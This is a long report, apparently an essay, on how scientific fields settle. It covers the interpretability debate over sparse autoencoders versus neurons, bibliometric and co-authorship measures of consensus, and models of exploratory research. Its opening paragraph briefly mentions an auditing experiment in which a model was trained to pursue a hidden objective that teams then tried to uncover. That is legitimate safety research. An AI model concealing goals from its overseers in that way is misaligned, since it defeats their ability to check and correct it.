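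Defenders of autoencoders fairly answered some of this criticism by pointing out that a probe can find only a concept somebody has already thought of and labelled, whereas an autoencoder may reveal one nobody was looking for. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data all succeeded, partly with the help of autoencoders, though searching the training data by meaning also worked well. *Methodological disaster zone*, from Stanford University, cites a reply to AxBench which maintains that autoencoders can beat the same simple methods after all.

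### The return to neurons

Nick Cammarata helped write the work that introduced the cat-and-car neuron. In October 2026, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, he argued that he and his colleagues had misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that, when a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately, roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

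Cammarata thinks that neurons extend their meanings step by step. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the first and last meanings would call the neuron polysemantic. He attributes the messiest neurons in Inception v1 to faults in the network's design. When he retrained the network with ordinary improvements, at the same size and on the same data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer, up from almost none.

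Such percentages depend heavily on who is judging and how. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an earlier study in which people could quickly suggest a clear meaning for 35 per cent of neurons. Models and tools have improved since, but the criteria also differ, and Cammarata admits that his figure changes with what one counts as "one thing". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to both. That may be right, but people can find some resemblance between almost any two objects if they look for one.

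Predictions are a better test. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, had AI agents describe neurons in a newer Qwen model, then had another model use the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95 per cent accurate, though the comparison was with random text, which made the task fairly easy. The researchers also switched neurons off and substituted activations simulated from the descriptions. For strong activations, this undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

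In related work that Anthropic published in November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. For example, one neuron fires for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These seem unrelated, but the neuron contributes the name "John" in both cases (the tool is John the Ripper). In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90 per cent, because a neuron could contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions without ever contributing two at once.

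Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, then gave neurons much the same practical test that autoencoders had failed. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons did better at changing a model's behaviour, where they roughly matched trained methods. They also need no training of their own.

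### Replies to the neuron work

*Media Monitor* reports three sceptical reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's inner workings. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far.

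Hilton's objection could hold even if neurons are readable, because a model can have far too many of them to follow. When Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the parts of the model they studied, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Explaining one step of the largest model completely would therefore mean reading hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bushnaq's warning applies here too, since a 2.9 per cent rise in loss may hide a larger drop in ability.

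testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that the results depend on which prompts researchers study. People hoped that interpretability would reveal harmful behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen, and a description based on ordinary text may miss it.

Both approaches may be partly right. Language models also have a residual stream, a running total that each layer reads and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition there, where the need to save space is greater, but not in the neurons. Anthropic extracted its 34 million features from the residual stream, so that work could still be necessary even if the neurons are clean.

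### Was the effort wasted?

Some of this effort was probably wasted. DeepMind's release for Gemma 2 alone took about 15 per cent as much computing as training the nine-billion-parameter version of that model. The most damaging checks, a linear probe and a network with random weights, took little computing and were already familiar. Researchers had used random weights to expose faults in a different interpretability method in 2018.

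The programme's shared tools, however, made its failures easy to find. SAEBench showed that improving the usual scores did not reliably make autoencoders more useful, and DeepMind's team published its negative results less than a year after its big release. Researchers could also apply what they had built to neurons. They had turned to autoencoders for circuit tracing, which finds the components behind a particular behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through neurons instead. They found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as autoencoders do, and that about 100 neurons control its behaviour on a grammar task. Cammarata's audit would also have been very hard in 2023, before AI agents could examine thousands of neurons.

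With these tools, the field corrected its opinion of autoencoders within about two years, but not the older belief in superposition that had made autoencoders seem necessary. Tigges and colleagues cite eight papers from 2021 to 2026 by researchers who kept studying neurons anyway. These researchers resemble the members of March's simulation who are slow to adopt the group's view and from whom the group learns. Opinion may now be moving quickly again. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced the addition of 8.6 million neurons from nine models on 9 November, a few weeks after Cammarata's essay, while inneratom-ai was still planning an independent test of the 90 per cent figure. The original evidence for superposition in Inception v1 had been thin as well. The idea came from a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. Cammarata writes that it was the only such circuit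 he ever saw and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second.

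## Signs that a field is settling, and how far they can be trusted

By mid-2024, research on sparse autoencoders had several of the usual signs of a settled field, but within a year one of its leading groups made it a lower priority. Sociologists and physicists have looked for more reliable signs, including in the words researchers use and in who works with whom. Most of these signs measure agreement or collaboration, which don't guarantee that researchers have found something true.

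### Textbooks, tests and departures

Newcomers to a settled field learn its accepted problems from textbooks and courses. Its researchers test their ideas on shared problems or materials, argue less about fundamentals, and write shorter papers, as Kuhn's electricians did. Brenner's 1963 verdict suggests another sign, that founders leave once the remaining work looks routine to them. The table gives dates for four of these signs in the historical cases.

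| Field | Shared material, test or standard | Textbook | Disputes over fundamentals | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | Seven phages, 1944 | 1965 | Faded by the early 1960s | Several left, from about 1950 |
| Computer security | Orange Book, 1983 | 1988 | Returned in the mid-1980s | Stayed while the field moved on |
| Climate modelling | Common simulation, 1990 | 1986 | Narrowed by 1979, but continued over methods | Stayed |
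| Machine learning | Speech contest, 1987 | 2016 (deep learning) | Set aside from the late 1980s | Deep learning's founders stayed |

These signs appeared at different stages. Phage researchers agreed on which viruses to study and started their summer course while biologists still disagreed about what genes are made of. James Watson's textbook came twenty years later, after most of the classical problems had been solved. The best-known deep learning textbook appeared four years after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Both textbooks recorded what researchers already agreed on, while the shared viruses and contests had helped them reach that agreement.

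Textbooks and institutions can wrongly suggest that a field has settled, as they did in computer security. By 1988 the field had an official standard, an evaluation centre and a textbook on building systems around a security kernel, but within about ten years most of the field had given up that approach. The Pentagon could set up the centre and publish the standard without waiting for researchers to agree, so both were better evidence of the Pentagon's commitment than of the state of the science.

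Founders' departures are even harder to interpret as a sign that a field is settling. Delbrück lost interest in heredity too early for his departure to show that its main problems were solved. Counting departing founders would also hide the difference between Brenner, who expected the remaining work to succeed without him, and MIRI's leaders, who expected theirs to fail.

### Early attempts at measurement

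In 1970 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, tried to measure how fast fields move by how quickly their researchers stop citing older papers. His index closely matched the usual ranking of disciplines from "hard" to "soft". Evans and colleagues recount that in 1976 a team including the sociologist Stephen Cole found that the index tracked the growth of each field's literature instead. In a fast-growing field most papers are recent, so most citations will be to recent papers. Alignment is an extreme case, because its literature has grown so quickly that authors who picked their references at random would seem to be working in a very fast-moving science.

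Cole then looked for consensus more directly, and in 1983 he reported finding it in the core knowledge that undergraduate textbooks teach. At the research frontier, however, the level of consensus in reviewers' judgements and citations differed little between disciplines at opposite ends of the ranking. Scientists in every field apparently argue about new results, so a count of disputes is of little use unless it separates disputes about foundations from disputes about new results.

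Other measures depended heavily on how people interpreted them. According to *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, Hargens claimed that fields whose journals reject more papers have less consensus, and Cole and two co-authors replied that other factors explained the difference. Fanelli found that social scientists report support for their hypotheses far more often than physical scientists do. The usual interpretation is that evidence in the social sciences is more ambiguous, though the result might look like agreement.

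The length of texts was a better measure. Researchers who share fundamentals can leave them out of their writing, and in several studies the average length of dissertations and their abstracts put disciplines in nearly the expected order. The share of journal pages taken up by graphs also did this, perhaps because a graph fits agreed knowledge into a small space. Evans and colleagues point out that neither measure captures the speed of discovery, and that online publishing may make both obsolete because it limits space less.

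### Counting words

Evans and colleagues based their own measures on vocabulary. They sampled 167,959 articles, a random 5 per cent of those from 1991 to 2011 that Web of Science, a large index of publications, assigned to eight disciplines. They pooled each discipline's titles and abstracts into seven three-year periods and calculated three scores.

The first score is for consensus. Researchers who agree on their questions and methods should use the same words over and over. Let *p*(*w*) be the share of a text made up by the word *w*, and *V* the number of different words. The text's entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*(*w*) log *p*(*w*), which reaches its maximum, log *V*, when every word is equally common. The score is

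consensus = 1 − *H* / log *V*.

The second score, for rapid discovery, measures how much of the vocabulary changes. If two consecutive periods use *V*₁ and *V*₂ different words, and *S* words appear in both,

rapid discovery = 1 − *S* / √(*V*₁*V*₂).

The third, for a stable core, also compares two periods but gives more weight to common words. If *f*(*w*) and *g*(*w*) are the numbers of times a word appears in each period,

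stability = Σ *f*(*w*)*g*(*w*) / √(Σ *f*(*w*)² × Σ *g*(*w*)²).

In a hypothetical example, a tiny field's papers use "gene" 90 times and "plaque" 10 times in one period, then "gene" 80 times and "enzyme" 10 times in the next. Consensus in the first period is 0.53. Rapid discovery is 0.5, because half of each period's vocabulary is missing from the other, but stability is 0.99, because "gene" dominates both periods. A field can therefore replace many of its minor terms while its core stays the same, as Kuhn's account of normal science would lead us to expect.

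On average, the natural sciences scored higher than the social sciences on all three measures. Disciplines with more consensus also had more stable cores (*R*² = 0.95) and, less consistently, faster discovery (*R*² = 0.69). Physics had the most stable core and political science the least. But chemistry changed its vocabulary faster than physics did, as did sociology compared with economics. Economics also had a more stable core than biology, possibly because economists rely heavily on mathematical models.

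In *Measuring paradigmaticness*, a set of slides for a Princeton reading group, Kindel (2019) asks what these scores measure. Evans and colleagues checked them against the reputations of the disciplines, but a reputation for being scientific is not evidence of a paradigm. Titles and abstracts also show how authors present their work, which may differ from what they do. Nobody has established whether paradigms belong to disciplines, subfields or single topics. This matters for the cases in this report because molecular biology was one part of biology, and an average over the whole discipline could have hidden the change there.

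Consensus scores may also rise with sample size, even if researchers agree no more than before, because larger samples contain more rare words, which tend to raise log *V* faster than *H*. Physics had at least 450,000 words in every period, while political science never had more than 60,000. Evans and colleagues got similar results from broader samples and from phrases of up to five words, but comparing samples of equal length would be a more direct check.

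The study also compares disciplines with each other, whereas signs of settling should appear within one field over time. Evans and colleagues do suggest that a discipline with high consensus in two successive periods but low stability between them may have exchanged one paradigm for another. Machine learning before and after 2012 would be a good test case.

### Counting collaborators

Researchers who share questions and techniques can also work together more easily. In *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015), Bettencourt and Kaiser study networks that link any two authors who have written a paper together. A new field usually consists of small, separate clusters. As it grows, these join into one giant group in which a chain of co-authors links nearly everyone.

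For a field with *N* authors, the total number of links *E* closely follows the formula

*E* = *E*₀*N*^α,

where *E*₀ and α are constants for that field. Each link belongs to two authors, so the average author has 2*E*/*N* = 2*E*₀*N*^(α−1) collaborators. If α = 1, this average stays the same however large the field becomes. If α is above 1, the network becomes denser as it grows.

In string theory, *E*₀ = 0.09 and α = 1.36, and the giant group appeared when the field had 915 authors. The formula gives 2 × 0.09 × 915^0.36 ≈ 2.1 links per author at that point, close to the 2.0 that Bettencourt and Kaiser measured directly. Each time the number of authors doubles, the average rises by about 28 per cent, since 2^0.36 ≈ 1.28. The table compares string theory with four of the other eight fields.

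| Field | α | Authors when the giant group appeared | Links per author, by formula | Links per author, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String theory | 1.36 | 915 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Nanotechnology | 1.36 | 1,460 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Sustainability science | 1.27 | 6,285 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Prion diseases | 1.12 | 61 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| H5N1 bird flu | 1.05 | 18 | 7.4 | 3.7 |

The critical size varies enormously between fields, and the formula is sometimes far off at the critical point because it fits small networks poorly. Nobody could therefore have used the formula to predict when a particular field would come together. The nine fields may still approach the transition in the same way. Bettencourt and Kaiser compare them to different liquids, which boil at different temperatures but follow the same mathematics near the boiling point. Just before a field comes together, its clusters form a chain, with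 a few people connecting each cluster to the next. The data near the transition are noisy, and Bettencourt and Kaiser call the evidence for a common pattern only suggestive.

An earlier paper by Bettencourt and Kaiser, *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (2008), examined eight fields. Cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can take place near room temperature, was the only one that showed no densification, and it never formed a giant group. It had 1,637 authors and 871 publications, but its α was 0.99 ± 0.02. Quantum computing lacked a common framework before 1994–95 and started to become denser only then.

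A dense network shows that people are collaborating, but they can collaborate on a mistake, so the network test can't be relied on to expose bad science. *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, 2009) states that "pathological fields, seemingly, never undergo this transition", but cold fusion was its only example. Even if that is true, a field that undergoes the transition may be studying something that doesn't exist. The paper's data include research on cosmic strings, which are hypothetical defects left over from the early universe. Nobody has confirmed that they exist, yet research on them became denser (α = 1.21) and formed a giant group at 228 authors. Theorists could share calculations about cosmic strings whether or not there are any, while cold fusion researchers had no reliable experiment to share.

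According to Bettencourt and Kaiser, fear of a pandemic largely created the field of bird flu research, which may not have had concepts or techniques of its own. The field still formed a giant group, so the appearance of such a group doesn't show whether discovery or outside pressure brought a field together. Bird flu research also became denser very slowly, which might be a sign of outside pressure, but Bettencourt and Kaiser offer another explanation. Young scientists in temporary postdoctoral posts carry collaborations from one laboratory to the next, and these posts last about a third longer in biomedicine than in physics, so biomedical researchers move less often.

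Bettencourt and Kaiser also acknowledge that the transition is probably necessary for a successful field but not sufficient. Similar transitions occur in the network of everyone who has registered a US patent, and those people plainly don't form a single field.

Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, tested the pattern on a larger scale. They used a computer program to sort 189,000 preprints in condensed matter physics into 50 topics based on their titles and abstracts, with no information about authors. In 22 topics, the co-authors went from scattered clusters to a loose chain and then to a dense giant group. Another 17 reached only a large, loosely connected group, and 9 showed little or no sign of one. Co-author networks built from randomly chosen papers developed very differently, so adding more authors does not by itself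 explain the result.

But a topic without a giant group was not necessarily immature. Citron and Way found large groups in ten experimental topics once they used Web of Science, which covers experimental work better than the preprint archive. Laboratories in some fields collaborate less with one another. The result also depends on treating two people as permanently linked once they have written a paper together. When Citron and Way removed links that authors had not renewed within two or five years, many giant groups formed much more slowly or not at all.

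### Divisions between citations

Citations can reveal agreement among people who never work together. Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, studied how far citation networks divide into separate groups. The usual measure of this is modularity, which in simplified form is

modularity = (share of citations within groups) − (share expected if authors ignored the groups).

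Modularity is the share of citations that stay within groups, minus the share expected if authors ignored the division. With two equal groups the expected share is half, so modularity is 0.4 when 90 per cent of citations stay within groups and 0.1 when 60 per cent do. Shwed and Bearman found that such divisions became less important as scientists came to agree that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. They then applied the method to disputes over whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether vaccines cause autism.

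*Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman, 2012), a reply to critics, distinguished three patterns of research. Climate change research followed a spiral, in which recent answers quickly led to new questions. Smoking research in the 1950s went in circles, returning to old questions. Research on vaccines and autism stayed flat, because scientists kept responding to irrelevant criticism from outside. The distinction is useful because a field can produce many papers in any of the three patterns.

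Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected that Shwed and Bearman's method does not separate citations that support a paper from those that attack it, so two camps that constantly attack each other's work could look united. Shwed and Bearman answered that sorting citations requires expert judgement, which their method was designed to avoid because the experts may belong to one of the camps. Avoiding expert judgement helps an outsider such as a court or a funder, but the citations remain ambiguous, and the outsider would still need to read some of the papers.

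Modularity can also change for reasons unrelated to consensus. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* examined two HIV/AIDS journals from 1988 to 2008, linking papers that cited the same sources. The field was advancing rapidly, but modularity generally rose because its research communities were growing apart. Modularity then dropped sharply around the time the journals began labelling articles by discipline.

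Shared references can also mislead because authors may have copied them from one another. *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences* reduced this risk by comparing papers published at almost the same time, around January 2012. Authors who cited the same literature without having seen each other's papers were more likely to have a common background.

### AI safety and AI ethics

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used co-authorship to find out whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers, who are both concerned with harm from AI, belong to one field. Safety researchers mostly study how to control advanced systems, while ethics researchers study present harms such as bias and surveillance. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 216 key terms,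 then used a language model to judge each abstract, which left 6,442 papers. They classed each author as safety, ethics or mixed by the key terms in their papers, and built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

The study's main finding is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one group. If authors in two groups of these sizes chose partners at random, about 50 per cent would, so the separation is large. But the 83.1 per cent figure appears to leave out mixed authors, who are 51 per cent of the network. The study also reports that 73.5 per cent of safety authors' links and 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' links stay within their own group. These percentages imply that for every 100 links between safety authors, there are about 77 between ethics authors and 36 between the two groups. If mixed authors are left out, the share of links within one group is (100 +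 77) / (100 + 77 + 36), or 83.1 per cent, which matches the main finding.

Some of these mixed authors may connect the two fields, while others may only have used one key term from the other field's list. For instance, "transparency" counted towards ethics and "AI transparency" towards safety. The study shows that specialists on each side seldom work together, but it provides much less evidence about everyone else.

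Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the groups fragile, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths across the divide. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the same people still lay on 52.9 per cent of the paths. Most scientific networks depend on a few prolific collaborators, and this one would do so even without a difference between safety and ethics.

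A chain of at most five co-authorship links connects 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety authors, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs and 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics authors. An ethics author is so slightly more likely to be within five links of a given safety author than of another ethics author. If the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure for safety–ethics pairs would be 21.5 per cent, so the two groups are still somewhat separate, but ethics authors are also loosely connected to each other. Within seven links, the difference between safety–ethics pairs and pairs within a group is small enough to be due to chance.

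These results support the idea that "alignment" covers more than one research community, but they don't show whether safety research has settled. Applying Bettencourt and Kaiser's test would require counting safety authors and the links between them each year to see whether the network becomes denser. A count based only on conference papers would miss much of the older work on alignment, which often appeared in forum posts and institutes' own reports. Even a dense network could mean only that large laboratories put many names on each paper.

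### What an observer can know at the time

Courses, textbooks, benchmarks and official standards are visible as soon as they exist. An observer can also calculate vocabulary scores, modularity and the density of a co-authorship network every year, at least when the field's boundaries are clear, which they seldom are early on. Bettencourt and Kaiser think it is probably impossible to identify a field's earliest papers without knowing what came later, because those papers borrow their language and references from older subjects.

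Even a clear change in such a measure may be temporary. *From Division to Unity* (Bao, Cao and colleagues, 2024) classified 11 million social science papers from 1990 to 2021 to trace computational social science, which uses large datasets and computer models to study society. The field's papers had no distinct identity in the 1990s but formed a recognisable cluster by 2014. At that point the field would have seemed to be separating for good, but by 2021 it had blended back into the surrounding disciplines. This was apparently because other social scientists had adopted its methods, which would make the cluster's disappearance partly a sign of success.

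A field's stage of development is harder still to judge from inside. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, followed 72 fields by their yearly share of preprints in a large archive. To compare fast and slow fields, they converted each year *t* to a common scale,

*t*′ = (*t* − *a*) / *b*,

where *a* is the time of the field's peak and *b* the width of its rise and fall. At the creation stage, papers had about two authors on average, against 4.5 in late decline. The early authors were also more varied, and worked in about 17 fields over their careers, compared with 8 for the late ones. References to earlier preprints increased steadily, while the most cited papers appeared before the peak.

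Small teams with mixed backgrounds are therefore a plausible sign of exploration, and one that is visible at the time. But Singh and colleagues could assign papers to stages only because they already knew when each field had peaked. They excluded any field that peaked less than three years before the end of their data. The number of alignment papers was still growing in 2025, so nobody can yet calculate *a* or *b* for the field, or tell whether its present teams belong to its early or middle years.

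## What is gained and lost when exploratory researchers leave

Some exploratory researchers choose to leave a settling field, as Sydney Brenner did at the height of his reputation, while others lose their jobs, as MIRI's agent foundations team did. Those who remain often work faster because they spend less time arguing about basic questions. But if the field has chosen the wrong approach, the remaining researchers may have lost the only colleagues who were still testing alternatives.

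### What settled fields do well

Researchers who share methods can build on one another's results, as phage workers did once they had agreed to study the same seven viruses. They also have something definite to teach, so a physicist could learn the basics of phage research in a summer course.

Kuhn thought that normal science even produces the evidence that later overturns it, because people notice an anomaly only if they know exactly what to expect. For example, the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slowly, mostly because other planets pull on it. By the late nineteenth century, astronomers had calculated these pulls carefully enough to identify an unexplained remainder of about 43 arcseconds a century, roughly a hundredth of a degree. They could not have found it without nearly two centuries of work on the details of Newton's theory.

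The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit showed that something was wrong, but not what should replace Newton's theory. Einstein explained it in 1915 with his general theory of relativity, which grew out of an attempt to reconcile gravity with his earlier theory of space and time. A field that studies one theory in great detail still needs people working on others.

### Dividing researchers between methods

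In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher considers how many people should work on the less promising method. In his model, each extra researcher makes a method more likely to succeed, but adds less than the one before, so putting everyone on the most promising method wastes effort.

Suppose six chemists want to find the structure of a molecule, and only one of two methods can work. Method A is the right one with probability 0.7, and method B with probability 0.3. If *n* people use the right method, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 1/2^*n*. With *n* chemists on A and the rest on B, the group's chance of success is

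0.7(1 − 1/2^*n*) + 0.3(1 − 1/2^(6−*n*)).

This is 69 per cent if all six use A, 83 per cent if one uses B, and 88 per cent, the highest possible, if two do. But if each chemist chooses the more promising method, all six will use A.

Kitcher argued that ambition can improve how the chemists divide themselves between the two methods. Suppose the chemists who use the successful method share the credit equally. If all six use A, each can expect 0.69/6 ≈ 0.11 of the credit, while someone who switched to B could expect 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. One chemist will therefore switch, but a second will not, because sharing the credit for B would bring only about 0.11, compared with 0.14 for staying with A. The group ends up with five on A and one on B, which is close to the best arrangement.

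The chemist on B will fail 85 per cent of the time. Yet if that chemist left, the group's chance of success would fall by 15 percentage points, whereas losing one of the five on A would lower it by about 2. A funder who judged people by their individual results could easily cut the chemist whose departure would most harm the group's chances.

### Giving up too early

In Kitcher's model, researchers know in advance how promising each method is. Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, studied groups that have to find this out from their own results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes Zollman's 2007 model, which has four steps.

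1. Method A is familiar and succeeds half the time. Method B succeeds with probability 0.5 + *f*, but the researchers think the true figure might be 0.5 − *f*.
2. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better. Those above 0.5 use B and the others use A.
3. Everyone tries their chosen method a fixed number of times, then sees their own results and those of their neighbours in a network.
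4. Everyone revises their belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

If a researcher sees *s* successes in *m* trials of B, the odds that B is better are multiplied by

((0.5 + *f*) / (0.5 − *f*))^(2*s* − *m*).

Trials of A do not affect these odds. If everyone switches to A, nobody produces more evidence about B, and the group never returns to it. The opposite mistake is easier to correct, because people who wrongly prefer B keep using it and seeing how it performs.

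Suppose B really succeeds 60 per cent of the time, so *f* = 0.1, and everyone begins with a belief of 0.6, or odds of 1.5. A group that gets four successes in ten trials multiplies its odds by 1.5^(−2) ≈ 0.44. Its belief drops to 0.4 and it gives up on B. The chance of four or fewer successes is

Σ C(10, *s*) × 0.6^*s* × 0.4^(10−*s*), for *s* from 0 to 4, or about 17 per cent.

If one group runs this test and everyone else accepts its result, the field loses the better method 17 per cent of the time. If three groups each finish their own ten trials before hearing from the others, the chance that all three abandon the better method is only about 0.17³, or 0.5 per cent. If even one group continues, it can use its later results to persuade the others to return.

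Some of this improvement comes from running thirty trials instead of ten. But if the three groups pooled their thirty results before deciding, they would still all abandon B about 10 per cent of the time, so keeping the groups apart helps even with the same amount of data. The drawback is a 42 per cent chance that at least one of the separate groups will be unlucky and spend some time using the worse method.

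The example leaves out a lot. Real researchers can run more trials before deciding, choose among many methods, and doubt a result from a laboratory they don't trust. They may also return to an abandoned method out of curiosity, without any new evidence.

### When separation helps

In Zollman's simulations, researchers arranged in a ring, each hearing from only two neighbours, chose the better method more often but more slowly than researchers who all heard from one another. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations at least 10,000 times for each of many settings and found that the ring's advantage in accuracy depends on the problem being hard.

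Zollman had assumed that the better method succeeded 50.1 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the other. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group fell below two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. Larger groups also had little to gain from the ring. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better method in 99.12 per cent of runs, after an average of 20 rounds. The ring found it in every run, but took 1,977 rounds.

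Separation therefore helps when there are few researchers, there is little data and the methods differ only slightly. Rosenstock and colleagues add that withholding results is an odd remedy for a shortage of data. They prefer researchers who are stubborn or curious enough to keep investigating both methods, or a rule that nobody rejects a theory until there is enough evidence. Either would let everyone see all the results. Their argument supports keeping exploratory researchers more than it supports isolating them.

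Zollman (2025) agrees in *Beliefs and Social Networks* that the value of diversity depends on how hard the problem is. He also cites several experiments in which groups searching for good solutions sometimes did better when their members knew less about one another's attempts. But Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the mechanisms that preserve diversity can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

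Nobody knows which real fields resemble the hard cases. Agent foundations in 2024 had few researchers and little data, but its researchers were not choosing between two methods with measurable success rates.

### Why few people take the risk

Zollman describes exploration as a public good, because each explorer risks trying something worse while the whole group learns from the result. Evidence from biomedical chemistry fits this description. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) used about 6.5 million abstracts to build a network of chemicals, linking any two that appeared in the same article. Of the links in articles from 1983 to 2008, 85.8 per cent repeated a known link, 12.4 per cent joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8 per cent involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed, although the number of untried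 links for every known link rose from 22 to 188.

Articles that took more risk received more citations. The average was 8.38 for articles with only known links, 11.00 for those with a new link and 12.90 for those with a new chemical. For a scientist who wants only citations, looking for a new link is worthwhile if

*p*(new) × 11.00 ≥ *p*(repeat) × 8.38,

where *p* is the chance that the project leads to a publication. New-link projects would have to succeed at least 76 per cent as often as repetitive ones, and new-chemical projects at least 65 per cent as often. Foster and colleagues think it unlikely that they do. They could not check, because failed projects leave no articles behind, so their conclusion that exploration doesn't pay depends on a plausible guess. They also found that winners of 137 scientific prizes took more of these risks than other scientists, and suggest that the hope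 of an exceptional success explains why anyone takes them.

Funding can make the problem worse. Bao and colleagues cite research showing that grant panels mark down novel proposals, though journals sometimes favour novel papers. Exploratory researchers may therefore run out of money before they have anything to publish.

A field can also lose its exploratory researchers without anyone changing their mind. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) uses a model in which labs that earn more credit have more influence on how new labs work. If risky projects are hard to fund and publish, cautious labs will multiply. Larger rewards for risky successes would help, but someone would have to decide which successes had really been risky.

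### When the famous papers stop changing

Explorers who stay may still find it hard to get anyone's attention. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects. For each subject, they correlated the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers in one year with the ranking in the next. A correlation of 1 would mean the order stayed the same. The predicted correlation rose from 0.25 in a field publishing 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one publishing 100,000.

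Chu and Evans suggest that readers who have too much to read make sense of a new paper by relating it to famous ones, so authors learn to present their work that way. New ideas also compete with so many others that few can gather support gradually. Papers that reached the most-cited 0.1 per cent typically took nine years to do so in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than a year in a field with 100,000.

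Another possibility is that fields grow because they have found something worth building on, and keep citing it for the same reason. Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplementary information that they cannot rule this out directly. When they compared each field with itself and allowed for the passage of time, ten times as many papers raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Without those adjustments, the same increase in size gives about 0.25, so most of the 0.25 seems to come from the age of fields or from lasting differences between them.

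A field can also progress rapidly while its list of famous papers stays the same. The most-cited paper in molecular biology every year since 1982 describes a way to measure small amounts of protein with a dye, yet Chu and Evans concede that nobody would call the field stagnant. Its researchers could keep using the dye while changing their minds about almost everything else.

### The dispute over declining disruption

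Some researchers believe that the whole of science has become less exploratory. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), which Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published in *Nature* in 2023 under a different title, studied 45 million papers and 3.5 million patents. It measured whether later researchers who cite a paper also cite the work it built on:

*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*).

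Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only the references. A paper that makes its predecessors obsolete scores close to 1, and one that people always cite along with its predecessors scores close to −1. The average score fell in every broad field. In the physical sciences, according to the *Nature* version, it dropped from 0.36 in 1945 to about 0 in 2010. The number of highly disruptive papers each year stayed roughly constant, but their share fell as the literature grew.

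Critics replied that the measure reflects changes in how people cite and how databases record citations. Alexander Petersen and colleagues pointed out that reference lists have grown longer, which makes a later paper more likely to cite something on the original paper's list. This raises *b* and *c* and lowers *D* even if new ideas are as original as ever. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues attributed the reported decline to papers for which the database lists no references. For these papers *b* and *c* are zero, so a single citation gives the maximum score of 1, and such entries are more common among older papers. Park's team answered that a decline remains after allowing for these papers.

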